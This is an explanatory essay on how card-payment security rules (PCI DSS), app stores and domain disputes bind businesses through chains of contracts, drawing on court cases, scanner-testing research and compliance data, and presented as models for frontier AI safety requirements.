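# Private standards enforced by contract: card security, app stores and domain disputes as models for AI safety

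## How contracts turn private rules into binding ones

Companies and industry bodies write many of the rules that businesses follow, and contracts make those rules binding. A shop that wants to take payment cards, for example, signs an agreement with a bank in which it promises to follow the card industry's security standard. The owner had no part in writing the standard and may live in a place with no statute on the subject. A shop that breaks the rules can still have to pay charges and can eventually lose the ability to take cards. The University of Virginia warns its departments that fines start at $25,000 for each type of card, and that the university could lose card payments after a breach. The university enforces its own card policies in a similar way, since its payments office can shut off the card account of any department that ignores them.

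A private standard is a set of requirements that comes from a company or industry body rather than a legislature or agency. It can become binding through a contractual chain, a series of agreements in which each party must impose the same rule on the next. Card networks, for example, impose security rules on banks, which must impose them on shops. The chain usually gets its force from a chokepoint, a service that the regulated party needs and that few suppliers control. Card acceptance is one chokepoint. App distribution is another, because Apple and Google admit an app to their stores only if its developer accepts their review rules. Similarly, companies that sell addresses ending in .com must bind their customers to a dispute procedure from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

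These arrangements are common well beyond technology. *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh, 2007) found that more than half of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors imposed environmental requirements through their supply contracts. Contracts have always had terms on quality and safety, but *Using Transnational Commercial Contracts to Regulate Business* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes a newer practice of writing a whole code or technical standard into the contract and making it binding all along the supply chain. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes using markets in a similar way to govern artificial intelligence, through insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence alongside regulation.

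Unlike a contract, a statute binds everyone in its territory, willing or not, and the state enforces it. A voluntary pledge is weaker than either, because a company that drops its pledge usually owes nobody anything. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favour voluntary private standards for AI but concede that sceptics expect them to produce more "ethics washing", or professions of principle with little substance. A certificate that no one requires may impress customers, but a firm that fails the audit loses only the certificate. The wording of the rule can be identical in every case. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, is optional for a firm until a customer it depends on writes it into a contract.

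### Five jobs

For a private standard to bind anyone, someone has to write it and someone has to pass it down to the businesses it covers. Someone must then check whether those businesses comply, punish those that do not, and hear their appeals.

One organisation need not do all five. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012), which maintains the card security standard, says that it leaves penalties for non-compliance to the card brands. Cafaggi (2024), in *Transnational Private Regulation of Environmental Sustainability through Commercial Contracts*, describes a typical split in global supply chains. The lead firm, which has the most market power, tends to write the rules itself. It shares the checking with suppliers and certifiers, and leaves much of the punishment to suppliers. He acknowledges that accurate evidence on this split is missing.

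Delegation saves the lead firm money, but a supplier that polices its own subcontractors needs a reason to do it well. The subcontractors are often very small firms with little money or technical skill, and Cafaggi sees them as the main obstacle to putting standards into practice. Appeals are perhaps the easiest task to leave incomplete. The business that ends up paying may have no contract with the organisation that set the charge, which matters a great deal in contract law.

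### What contract law allows

A contract binds only the parties to it, a principle lawyers call privity. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), an employee had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, and a federal agency wanted to sue the employer over his treatment. The agency had not signed the agreement, so the agreement did not stop it. "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty", the Court wrote. In private regulation, this means that a card network generally cannot sue a shop in contract over a promise the shop made only to its bank. It also means that a private regime cannot sign away a public regulator's powers.

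Chains of contracts are a way around the first difficulty. A lead firm requires its direct suppliers to put certain terms in their contracts with subcontractors, which Cafaggi calls "cascading compliance". The lead firm can enforce this requirement only against its direct suppliers. But if it also keeps a list of approved firms, it can remove a subcontractor even though the two have no contract, so exclusion reaches further down the chain than a claim for damages.

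Charges pass down a chain of contracts through indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's loss. The New York Appellate Division's *Jetro Holdings, LLC v MasterCard Intl., Inc* (2018) shows how one-sided the result can be. Jetro, a wholesaler to grocery stores and restaurants, took MasterCard payments through PNC Bank. After hackers attacked Jetro's systems in 2011 and 2012, MasterCard charged PNC about $3.3 million for each year. Without needing a court order, MasterCard withheld the money from payments it owed to PNC, and PNC then withheld the same sums from Jetro.

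Jetro sued MasterCard, alleging that the charges broke MasterCard's own rules and were unlawful penalties. It lost before the court considered either point. Jetro had no contract with MasterCard, so it asked to assert PNC's rights instead. The judges refused because Jetro's promise to PNC was wider than PNC's obligation to MasterCard. By its own account, Jetro had agreed to cover even charges that MasterCard had no right to impose, so its payment settled only its own debt, not PNC's.

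Another retailer got past this obstacle. In *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc*, a Texas appeal court decision, Chief Justice Sudderth describes a $14.29 million charge that Visa imposed on Fifth Third Bank after hackers broke into Sally Beauty's payment system. Visa's rules gave the bank 30 days to appeal. Sally Beauty reimbursed the bank in exchange for the bank's legal claims against Visa, and so got a hearing on whether the charge was lawful.

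A contract may fix in advance the sum owed for a breach, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that punishes rather than compensates. For sales of goods in New York, the New York State Senate's *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* requires the sum to be reasonable in light of the harm and the difficulty of proving loss, and makes an unreasonably large sum void. California presumes that a sum in a commercial contract is valid unless the challenger shows that it bears no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have anticipated when they made the contract.

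Courts applying the California test to card charges have reached different results. In a case that the retailer Genesco brought against Visa, a federal court refused to dismiss the claim because, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported, the charges might bear no relationship to actual losses. That ruling only let the case continue. In Sally Beauty's case, the appeal court upheld a charge that the trial court had struck down. The retailer had objected that the money compensated other banks, not Visa. Sudderth answered that a party can recover what it foreseeably owes to others, as a building contractor does when a breach leaves it liable to subcontractors. The opinion also notes that Sally Beauty never argued that the amount was out of proportion to the banks' expected losses, so the decision supports card charges in general less strongly than the result suggests.

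English law gives a private regulator more room to charge openly for deterrence. The test in the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) is whether the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. In a second case decided with it, the judges upheld by six to one an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed a two-hour limit in a retail car park by almost an hour, although the charge was partly meant to deter long stays and did not measure any loss. Under California or New York law, a private regulator is safer with a sum that it can defend as an estimate of harm.

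### When the threat works

An enforceable charge may still change nothing. For a rule to deter, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from punishment has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule:

chance of detection × loss from punishment > gain from the breach

A hypothetical shop could save $40,000 a year by skipping the security work its contract requires. If checks catch one violation in ten and the penalty is $300,000, the expected loss is $30,000, so a shop that considers only money will skip the work. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected loss to $60,000, which makes compliance cheaper. A larger penalty could have the same effect, but only if the owner has enough to lose. If the whole business is worth $200,000, the owner cannot lose more than that whatever the penalty, so checks would have to catch more than one violation in five to make compliance cheaper.

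The shop also has to believe that the enforcer will punish violations. This credibility condition holds only if the enforcer would lose less by punishing a violation than by ignoring it. Suppose that a card network earns $2,000 a year from the small shop and $30 million from a supermarket chain. Ignoring a violation would cost the network, in fraud and lost trust, $10,000 in the shop's case and $5 million in the chain's. The network would expel the shop but not the chain, and the chain's managers can work out that the threat against them is not credible.

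A charge can deter violations even when a threat of expulsion is not credible. Say the chain saves $3 million a year by breaking the rule and has an even chance of being caught. A charge of $8 million makes its expected loss $4 million, which is enough to deter it. If the dispute over the charge costs the network $500,000, collecting is also much cheaper for the network than ignoring the violation. Real enforcers do keep the option not to collect. Under the Visa rules that Sudderth describes, Visa may decline to collect if it concludes that collecting is not in the best interests of its system as a whole, and the banks that suffered the fraud then get nothing from that programme.

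### Capture and exclusion

One objection to almost every private regime is capture, in which rules or their enforcement come to favour those who write the rules, pay for them or often appear before the people who apply them. *Private Internet Governance* (Kesan, 2003) examines a private scheme for online privacy and ICANN's handling of domain names. It concludes that government should set minimum standards, oversee private regulators to prevent capture, encourage more firms to take part and act as enforcer of last resort.

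Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic, though they accept the risk. The companies that adopt a standard are also the main judges of its worth, and critics fear that they will choose whichever standards body offers the weakest protections. Mueller and Yoo reply in part that the threat of public regulation discourages private bodies from weakening their standards, and that a poor standard should lose out when firms are free to adopt a better one. Enforcement through a chokepoint answers the complaint that nobody has to comply, but it also removes much of that freedom, so a bad rule can survive.

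That leads to exclusion, which means being shut out of a market, or bound by a rule, without a say or a realistic alternative. Du (2018), in *The Regulation of Private Standards in the World Trade Organization*, argues that private standards can harm trade and welfare just as mandatory government rules can, while states' duties under trade law to control them remain vague. Cafaggi worries about who pays for compliance when small suppliers have little to spend, and he wants firms with regulatory power to be legally liable for it. Ordinary contract law gives the weaker party only modest help. When deciding whether a fixed sum is a penalty, some California courts consider unequal bargaining power and the use of a standard form, and others ignore both. The sum can be valid there even if the parties never negotiated it.

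### What a frontier AI safety requirement contains

Safety requirements for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, usually cover four things. The developer must test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or evading human control. It must protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It must report serious incidents to a named body within a set time. Finally, it must accept limits on deployment, so that a model with worrying test results is withheld or restricted to some users until adequate safeguards are in place. Some of this resembles card security, where an assessor can look for a firewall. Capability tests are harder to check, because a model may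 have an ability that the test did not bring out. Mueller and Yoo make a related point when they contrast AI with air pollution. A regulator can set a number for emissions, but many AI risks have no simple measure. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm would not be parties to the developer's contracts, and they would have no claim under those contracts unless the terms gave them one.

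## Card security rules: how they reach shops and who pays the fines

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a list of measures for protecting card numbers and the other data a thief needs to use them. The big card networks began with separate security programmes and agreed on a common standard in 2004. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up a council to maintain it. Feig's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* reported that the announcement called the council independent. But the five founders share equally in owning and governing it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *About Us*, and each has made the standard part of its own compliance programme.

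The standard has twelve main requirements, each divided into many detailed instructions. A merchant must control the traffic into and out of its network, replace unsafe default settings, protect the card data it stores and encrypt data it sends over public networks. It must guard against malicious software, keep its own software secure, limit each employee's access to what the job needs and give every user a separate identity. The remaining requirements cover physical access, activity logs, regular testing and written security policies.

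Version 4.0, released in March 2022, was the first major update in over a decade. It added 64 of these detailed requirements, and businesses had until 31 March 2025 to adopt 51 of them, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements*. A revision, version 4.0.1, followed in June 2024. It clarified the text without adding or deleting any requirements and became the only active version at the end of that year, according to *PCI DSS v4.0 is being released now*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult.

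The 2025 changes included longer passwords and new duties for online shops. Two of those duties concern scripts, small programs that run in the customer's browser on a payment page. Criminals can alter them to copy card numbers. Businesses told the PCI Security Standards Council they needed more help to comply. In an episode of the *Coffee with the Council Podcast* recorded shortly before the deadline, the council's communications director listed new guidance and changes to one of the questionnaires merchants use to assess themselves.

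The council leaves punishment to the networks. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* states that Visa manages all enforcement for its own network, and the other networks run their own programmes. A shop that accepts cards from four networks therefore follows a single standard, which each network enforces separately through the shop's bank.

### From the network to the shop's suppliers

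Two kinds of bank connect a card network to the public. Issuers give cards to customers, and acquirers handle card payments for merchants. The federal appeals court opinion in *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated* (Duncan, 2023), a case about a restaurant and casino company, describes the contracts among them. The network has contracts with issuers and acquirers, and the acquirer has a contract with the merchant. The network has no contract with the merchant, and the issuer has none with the acquirer. Each of the existing contracts includes the network's rulebook in its terms, so the rulebook connects all four parties.

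At the time of the Genesco case, described below, Visa required an American bank to "comply, and ensure that its Merchants and Agents comply" with the standard. The current rule similarly holds issuers and acquirers responsible for their merchants and service providers, including the providers that merchants hire. If one of them falls short, Visa may charge the bank. The bank has to pay, and it "must not represent that Visa has imposed any assessment" (charge) on the merchant. On paper, a shop that objects to a charge therefore has a dispute with its own bank, not with Visa.

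At the second link, the acquirer's agreement binds the merchant. Landry's, the company in Duncan's case, had promised JPMorgan Chase that it would follow the networks' rules and the security standard, cooperate with investigators after a breach and reimburse the bank for any resulting charges. The agreement defined the rules "as they exist from time to time", so Landry's had in effect accepted future rules as well.

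The merchant must then bind its own suppliers, such as the company that hosts its website or runs its payment software. Under the rules in the Genesco case, an acquirer had to ensure that its merchants told Visa about these suppliers and that the suppliers met the same security requirements. Visa also keeps a public registry of compliant suppliers. Some kinds of supplier must register before any bank or merchant may use them, so Visa can exclude a supplier even when several contracts separate the two.

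A merchant's size determines how much proof of compliance it must provide. Visa sorts merchants into levels by their number of Visa transactions over twelve months, and the top level has traditionally started at six million. Merchants at that level need a formal yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while most others fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Visa may exclude franchised outlets from the count if they process their own payments, so a franchised restaurant can be at a lower level than its parent brand.

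A merchant's level affects only the proof of compliance it must give, since Visa expects every merchant to comply in full at all times. Visa waives the yearly proof for eligible merchants that put at least 75% of their transactions through chip terminals, approved encryption or a system that replaces card numbers with substitutes.

### Small fines and large recoveries

A network can charge an acquirer simply because a merchant has not complied or has not fixed a security problem. The amounts seem to vary considerably. Visa charged each of Genesco's two banks $5,000 and, in a later case, charged $10,000 for violations by a chain of liquor stores, while the University of Virginia warns its departments of larger charges.

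The charges that follow a theft of card data are far larger. Issuers have to refund customers, replace cards and watch accounts for fraud. The network estimates these losses, collects money from the acquirer of the merchant that failed to protect the data, and passes it to the issuers. Duncan explains that the network keeps only a management fee. Visa caps an acquirer's total liability and may choose an alternative if the charge would be catastrophic, while Mastercard can reduce or cancel a charge if there are mitigating factors.

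At the time of the Genesco breach, Visa's rules allowed recovery only if a theft involved at least 10,000 card numbers and a violation could have exposed the data. The second condition gives merchants a reason to comply, and Visa still says it may waive charges when investigators find no evidence of non-compliance before or during a breach.

The large charge provides most of the deterrence, but only merchants that hackers find have to pay it. In another federal appeal court opinion, *Spec's Family Partners v. First Data Merchant Servs*, Cook (2019) notes that the networks never impose this charge for non-compliance alone. A hypothetical merchant with a 2% yearly chance of a major theft and a likely charge of $10 million has an expected loss of $200,000 a year. A $10,000 fine, even if it were certain, would add only a twentieth of that. A merchant that thinks hackers will overlook it expects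 to lose much less, however bad its security is.

An acquirer can easily collect a fine, at least at first, by withholding the merchant's card takings, as PNC Bank did to the wholesaler Jetro. The merchant then has to sue to get the money back, whereas a regulator that imposes a fine usually has to collect it.

### Genesco v. Visa

The shoe and hat retailer Genesco sued Visa to recover $13 million in disputed fines. The lawsuit may have been the first by a retailer against a card network over the card security standard, according to Digital Transactions' *Retailer Genesco Sues Visa To Recover $13 Million in Disputed PCI Fines*.

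Between December 2009 and December 2010, hackers ran software on Genesco's network that could copy unencrypted card data on its way to the company's acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third. By June 2010, issuers were reporting fraud on cards that customers had used at Genesco's shops. In November, Genesco hired Trustwave, a forensic firm on the council's approved list. The fullest account is in *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee on what evidence the two sides had to share. The judge said, however, that his background section contained no findings of fact.

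Trustwave reported in January 2011 that Genesco had not fully met three of the twelve requirements. The company had not fully separated its card systems from the rest of its network. It had left a supplier's remote login open all the time, without a second login check. Its software for detecting altered files did not cover an important system folder.

A Visa employee who reviewed the findings in July 2011 agreed with Trustwave on the last two points but rejected the first, because the standard recommended separating card systems but did not require it. Visa still counted three violations in its formal finding on the breach. If the network and an approved investigator can disagree about what the standard requires, it matters who makes the final decision.

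The blogger Dissent (2013) reported in *Genesco takes VISA to court over data breach* that Visa fined each bank $5,000 and then added the much larger recovery charges. The total came to $13,298,900.16, and the two fines were less than 0.1% of it. The banks took the money from Genesco's accounts under their indemnities. MasterCard and American Express also had claims, and according to Genesco, the three networks sought about $15.6 million in total.

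The banks had the right to appeal to Visa. They and Genesco spent about a year asking for information to support an appeal, and Visa supplied some of it. In October 2012 they gave up the appeal because Visa would not release the rest and they considered the process biased in Visa's favour.

Genesco sued in March 2013. It argued that it had met the standard, which it said did not require encryption at the point where the hackers struck. It also argued that the forensic evidence showed no stolen accounts and that the charges were unlawful penalties. But Visa, in a court filing quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, called the breach one of the largest in its history, with millions of accounts at risk.

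Genesco had no contract with Visa, the obstacle that later defeated Jetro. It relied instead on claims against Visa that it had obtained from its banks, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices. In July 2013 Chief Judge William Haynes allowed the statutory claim to proceed. BakerHostetler's *Visa Loses Motion To Dismiss In Genesco Case* (2013) quotes him as writing that a "direct relationship with the defendant is not necessary" if the defendant's practice caused the loss. He also let the argument about penalties proceed, but in November he refused to give Genesco an early judgment before both sides had exchanged more evidence.

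The two companies settled in May 2016, so no court decided who was right. Genesco later reported a gain of $8.9 million from the settlement, about two-thirds of what Visa had charged. That is a good result for a merchant, and perhaps a sign that Visa saw some risk in a trial. But the settlement came more than five years after the breach, and a corner shop, without Genesco's sales of about $3 billion a year, could not have waited that long or paid the lawyers.

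### Two indemnities, two results

Landry's went to court with a weaker case. Hackers were in its payment systems from May 2014 to December 2015 and exposed about 180,000 Visa and Mastercard cards. Investigators blamed a shared administrator password that the company had not regularly changed and remote access that did not require a second login check. Visa charged Chase about $12.5 million. Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million, then took off roughly $3 million after an internal appeal. That left a combined total of about $20 million, or around $110 for each exposed card.

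Chase sued Landry's for the money and won. Landry's wanted a court to decide whether it had broken the standard, but Duncan held that it had agreed to leave that decision to the networks, so it did not matter whether the investigators' report was sound evidence. Landry's also sued the networks, asserting both Chase's rights and its own. The court dismissed all of these claims because it treated them as challenges to contracts between the networks and Chase. A merchant therefore seems less likely to repeat Genesco's success with a similar argument than it did in 2013, at least without a written transfer of its bank's claims.

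The liquor-store chain Spec's fared better under its contract. Hackers attacked its payment system in 2012 and 2013, and a later investigation found that the chain had not complied with the standard. Visa and Mastercard charged Citicorp, the acquiring bank. Citicorp demanded the money from First Data, which processed payments for Spec's, and First Data began withholding the chain's card takings, eventually holding back $6.2 million.

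The contract between Spec's and First Data included an indemnity for losses from any violation of the networks' rules, but it also excluded liability for "consequential" losses. Under Tennessee law, which governed the contract, these are losses that follow naturally but not inevitably from a breach. Cook found that the card charges fitted that description, because a merchant with weak security might never suffer a theft, and the networks might decide not to charge for one. Spec's therefore owed nothing for the charges, and First Data had broken the contract by keeping the takings. The court ordered First Data to return them with interest.

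First Data had argued that Spec's broke the contract first by neglecting card security. Although the networks treat compliance with the standard as essential, Cook answered that it was "peripheral" to what First Data expected from the deal, which was payment for its services.

Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes a similar 2017 ruling, in which another appeal court let a merchant rely on a limit to its liability. The Landry's agreement was harder to dispute because it named assessments, fines and penalties and required the merchant to reimburse them immediately.

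These rulings move the loss from the merchant to the processor or bank directly above it in the chain of contracts. They do not threaten the networks, which had already been paid. The processor or bank can write a tighter indemnity clause next time. Until it does, the merchant with poor security escapes the largest penalty for it, so a weak indemnity anywhere in the chain reduces the deterrent for the business at the end.

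### How much do statutes add?

Some American states have written parts of the standard into law. Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act of 2007 forbids businesses from keeping certain data, such as a card's security code, after a payment goes through. A business that breaks the rule and then suffers a breach must cover the issuers' reasonable costs. Nevada went further and has required businesses in the state that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS since 2010. In return, a compliant business owes no damages for a breach unless its own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it.

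Under Washington's 2010 law, issuers can recover the cost of replacing cards from a large business that failed to take reasonable care, unless the business had a valid certificate of compliance at the time of the breach.

These laws can do things that the contracts cannot. Minnesota and Washington give issuers a direct claim against a merchant with which they have no contract. Nevada can protect a merchant against lawsuits from its own customers, a reward that no card network can offer. But Nevada's approach also reduces accountability, because the council changes what state law requires each time it revises its standard.

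Still, enforcement seems to depend little on these statutes. Landry's had to cover more than $20 million in charges under ordinary contract law, and Spec's won its case on the same basis. The networks were charging banks for breaches nationwide when only a few states had such statutes. In Genesco's case, California's general unfair competition statute made the most difference, and it helped the merchant challenge the enforcer.

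### Who writes the rules and who hears complaints

An Executive Committee sets the council's policy. Its members represent the five founders and the "strategic members". According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Strategic Members*, strategic membership is open to "multinational acceptance marks", meaning international card brands, so even a very large retailer cannot qualify. China's UnionPay has joined the founders on the committee.

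Merchants can join the council as participating organisations, which elect a Board of Advisors. The board's role is only advisory, and the committee makes the decisions. Finextra's *PCI Security Standards Council elects board of advisors* reported that nearly 200 organisations chose 14 members at an early election, with some seats reserved for merchants. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Partnering for Global Payment Security*, the electorate later grew to more than 750 organisations and the board to 29 members, including Amazon, Walmart and Starbucks.

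Consultation also favours organisations with the time and money to take part. The PCI Security Standards Council asked its Board of Advisors, its principal participating organisations and a group of senior assessors for comments before publishing version 4.0.1, according to its *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Assessors know where the text is unclear, so it makes sense to ask them, but they also earn their living from checking compliance with it. A small shop has no representative unless a trade association speaks for it.

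In 2009, witnesses from the National Retail Federation, a trade group, and the craft chain Michaels told a US House subcommittee that the standard shifted the risk of fraud from the card companies to shops. They also complained that it was expensive, confusing and open to subjective interpretation. They pointed out that merchants kept card numbers partly because they needed them to answer disputed payments under the card companies' own procedures, and then had to spend money protecting them. The federation wanted the card system to stop requiring the numbers.

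In the card companies' defense, issuers pay for fraud that begins with someone else's carelessness, and without the recovery charges a merchant could leave them with most of that loss. A single standard is also simpler for merchants than five separate ones. But neither is a reason to deny a vote to the businesses that bear most of the cost of compliance. The networks owned the rule-maker from the start, so they did not need years of lobbying to capture it.

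Small shops have the fewest options. The standard applies to every device connected to the systems that handle card data, so a shop that runs its till and office computers on one network may have to secure them all. A large merchant can redesign its network and spread the cost over millions of sales. A small shop submits less evidence of compliance each year, but it must still meet every requirement that applies to it. It will usually sign whatever indemnity its bank presents, since giving up cards is rarely realistic.

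The public edition of Visa's rules also omits proprietary information and some details about network security (Visa, 2024). There are good reasons to withhold details that could help hackers, but merchants may find it harder to contest a charge under rules they cannot read in full.

Appeals go to the network that imposed the charge. For breaches up to March 2009, Visa's rules sent an acquirer's written appeal to a review committee, or to its Corporate Risk Committee if $500,000 or more was at stake. Internal appeals can succeed at least in part, as when Mastercard reduced the Landry's charge by $3 million. But only the acquirer can appeal, and a bank with a solid indemnity risks little of its own money. Chase did pass on Landry's arguments. Mastercard's rules make its decisions about whether a breach happened and who was responsible "conclusive". The court in that case enforced the agreed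 terms, and Landry's paid without any outside body having decided whether it broke the standard.

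## Card security rules: whether checks are sound and data is safer

Few merchants argue with a card network about a breach. Most encounter the standard through a routine check that they pass. There are three kinds of check, and the merchant usually pays for it.

The cheapest check is the self-assessment questionnaire, in which a merchant answers multiple-choice questions about its own security. Remote scans are normally done every three months. The merchant hires a company to probe its website and network over the internet for known weaknesses. The council approves scanning companies, which pay a fee and take a test to get on its list. The most thorough check is an on-site audit, in which an assessor inspects the settings of networks and databases, looks for missing software updates and interviews staff.

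Mastercard's levels resemble Visa's, with a yearly audit for merchants with more than six million transactions. Under Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*, a merchant with one to six million can use a questionnaire, though some versions also need a trained assessor to validate the answers. Smaller merchants use a questionnaire too. They do not have to prove their compliance to Mastercard, but their acquirers must show that they have a risk-management programme.

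Even the largest merchants can sometimes avoid an outside assessor. Mastercard accepts an audit report signed by an employee certified by the council or, unless the law forbids it, by one of the merchant's executives. Discover Global Network, by contrast, requires an outside assessor for merchants at its top level. These merchants must also run quarterly scans, but they only have to submit the results if Discover asks.

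The questionnaire depends heavily on the merchant's honesty and skill. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) examined the most comprehensive version for merchants, which has 340 questions. Of these, 271 concerned company policy or the abilities of the merchant's software, which no outsider could check automatically. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69 answers, or about 9% of all 340. The paper also found no direct legal penalty for lying on the form, although a card network might charge the merchant's bank after a theft.

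### A shop with 35 planted flaws

In 2019 Rahaman and colleagues tested how well the scanners work. They used OpenCart, a free program that many real shops use, to build an online shop with 35 security flaws. Six involved stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers, which a remote scan could not have found. The other 29 were within the scope of a scan. Under the standard and the council's scanning guide, a shop has to fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass.

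The researchers signed up as ordinary customers with six scanning services, four of which were on the council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service required, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left after a pass |
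|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

All six passed a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. They also missed two login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the shop's database, a common attack called SQL injection.

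Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology and got the same results for a sixth of the price. Scanner 5, the cheapest approved service, left fewer flaws than either.

Some services found a flaw and passed the shop anyway. Every service noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Stricter rules for vendors could solve that problem fairly easily. Other flaws are hard for any remote scanner to find. The shop's logs show that each scan sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so the services did make an effort. The researchers also ran four general website scanners to look for the flaws that the card scanners had missed, and they found very little more.

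The researchers then looked for similar flaws in real shops. They wrote a scanner with 17 tests that would not disrupt a working site and ran it on 1,203 sites that took card payments. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have failed the site, and 520 had two or more.

The 86% figure combines flaws of differing severity. The most common, on 760 sites, was a failure to check that nobody had altered scripts loaded from elsewhere. This is a real weakness, and the script rules that took effect in 2025 address a closely related danger. But the researchers rated it only medium in severity, because an attacker would first have to write a malicious script. Fewer sites had more urgent problems, with 169 sending sensitive information without encryption and 112 running remote-login software with known security holes.

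Smaller sites did worse on some tests. None of the 288 sites from the top of a popularity ranking had a database open to the internet, but 27 of the 105 from the bottom did.

The researchers did not have the shops' certificates, but assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan because acquirers require one. Some shops may have used a poor scanner, while others may have sent their bank a bad report, or none at all, and faced no consequences. The survey is good evidence that flawed shops can keep taking cards, but it does not show whether scanners or banks were more to blame.

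The experiment has other limits. It covered six services when the council's list had 97, and the researchers withheld the names because some vendors forbid customers to publish test results. The experiment did not cover on-site audits, so it is weak evidence about large merchants. Nobody seems to have published a replication, and the standard has since had a major update.

The council passed the findings to the companies that run its tests for scanning vendors. An experienced council member told the researchers that preventing vendors from gaming those tests was a priority, and that the council routinely warned or removed vendors after feedback from their customers. However, customer feedback is a weak safeguard. Merchants have a reason to complain about a scanner that is too strict, but they may not notice one that is too lenient, or may be happy with the result.

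### Who wants a strict check?

The same conflict of interest affects any check the merchant pays for. A vendor that fails many sites may lose customers to one that passes them. Rahaman and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because a single council approves all the vendors and could raise the minimum standard for all of them at once. If every vendor had to be strict, a merchant would gain nothing by shopping around for an easy pass.

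The acquiring bank, which receives the results, also has a conflict of interest. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, argue that a bank will hesitate to punish a merchant severely for fear of losing the merchant's business. A solid indemnity probably makes the bank even less interested in enforcement. Banks and networks also have far too many reports to read by hand, and Rahaman and colleagues suspect that they do not examine them closely.

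Park and Hastings recommend that an independent body monitor compliance and publish the results so that customers can avoid careless merchants. Publication might help with large retailers but would probably do less for a corner shop, whose customers are unlikely to look up its security record.

### Staying compliant between audits

The best-known figures on audits come from the telecoms company Verizon, which also works as an assessor. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) uses interim assessments, done before the final yearly one. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures roughly indicate how many stay compliant after passing.

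In 2016, 55.4% of the organisations were fully compliant at the interim stage. The share fell to 27.9% in 2019, recovered to 43.4% in 2020 and then fell every year, reaching 14.3% in 2023. Verizon suggests that the extra work of moving to version 4.0 contributed to the last drop.

The 14.3% figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because an organisation that misses a single measure is no longer fully compliant. On average, only 4.5% of the required measures were missing in 2023. Of the twelve main requirements, organisations did best at encrypting card data in transit, where 90.5% were fully compliant, and worst at regular security testing, where 47.6% were. In 38.5% of cases, assessors could not confirm that the organisation had done its vulnerability scans properly, so scanning is a problem for large organisations as well as small shops.

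If failures on the twelve requirements had been independent, only about 1% of the organisations would have met all twelve. The actual share was much higher, so the failures were probably concentrated in a group of weaker organisations.

Verizon does not state how many organisations were in the sample. The 2023 percentages fit a total of about 63, so 14.3% would be nine organisations. The 2022 figure of 32.4% fits 11 out of 34. Even if these were random samples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25% in 2023 and from 19% to 49% in 2022. Part of the drop may therefore be chance.

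The earlier figures had a firmer basis. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* described a database of about 2,400 assessment reports, growing by about 400 a year. The 2024 report combines data from six assessment firms, and Verizon warns that the sample may not be representative and that "bias undoubtedly exists". Many organisations with a valid pass are probably missing some required measure a few months later, but these numbers don't show that card security has collapsed since 2016.

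Verizon also has a commercial interest in reporting that most organisations struggle to stay compliant, because it sells help with compliance. Verizon (2024) advertises more than 100 assessors. But these organisations had already hired Verizon or one of its competitors, so the results do little to make assessors look good.

The figures do not include merchants that submit questionnaires. According to Digital Transactions, an earlier Verizon report described an audited company's pass as evidence of compliance only at that moment, and only for the sites and systems the assessor had sampled.

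### The claim that no compliant company has been breached

In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, defended the standard at a security conference by saying that no breached company had yet been found to have been compliant when it was breached (CU Times, 2009). Visa based this claim on forensic reviews of past breaches, according to a written statement quoted by Dissent (2009) in *Pointer*.

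The payment processors Heartland Payment Systems and RBS WorldPay had both been on Visa's list of compliant companies. Visa removed them after their breaches, about a week before Richey spoke, according to Computerworld.

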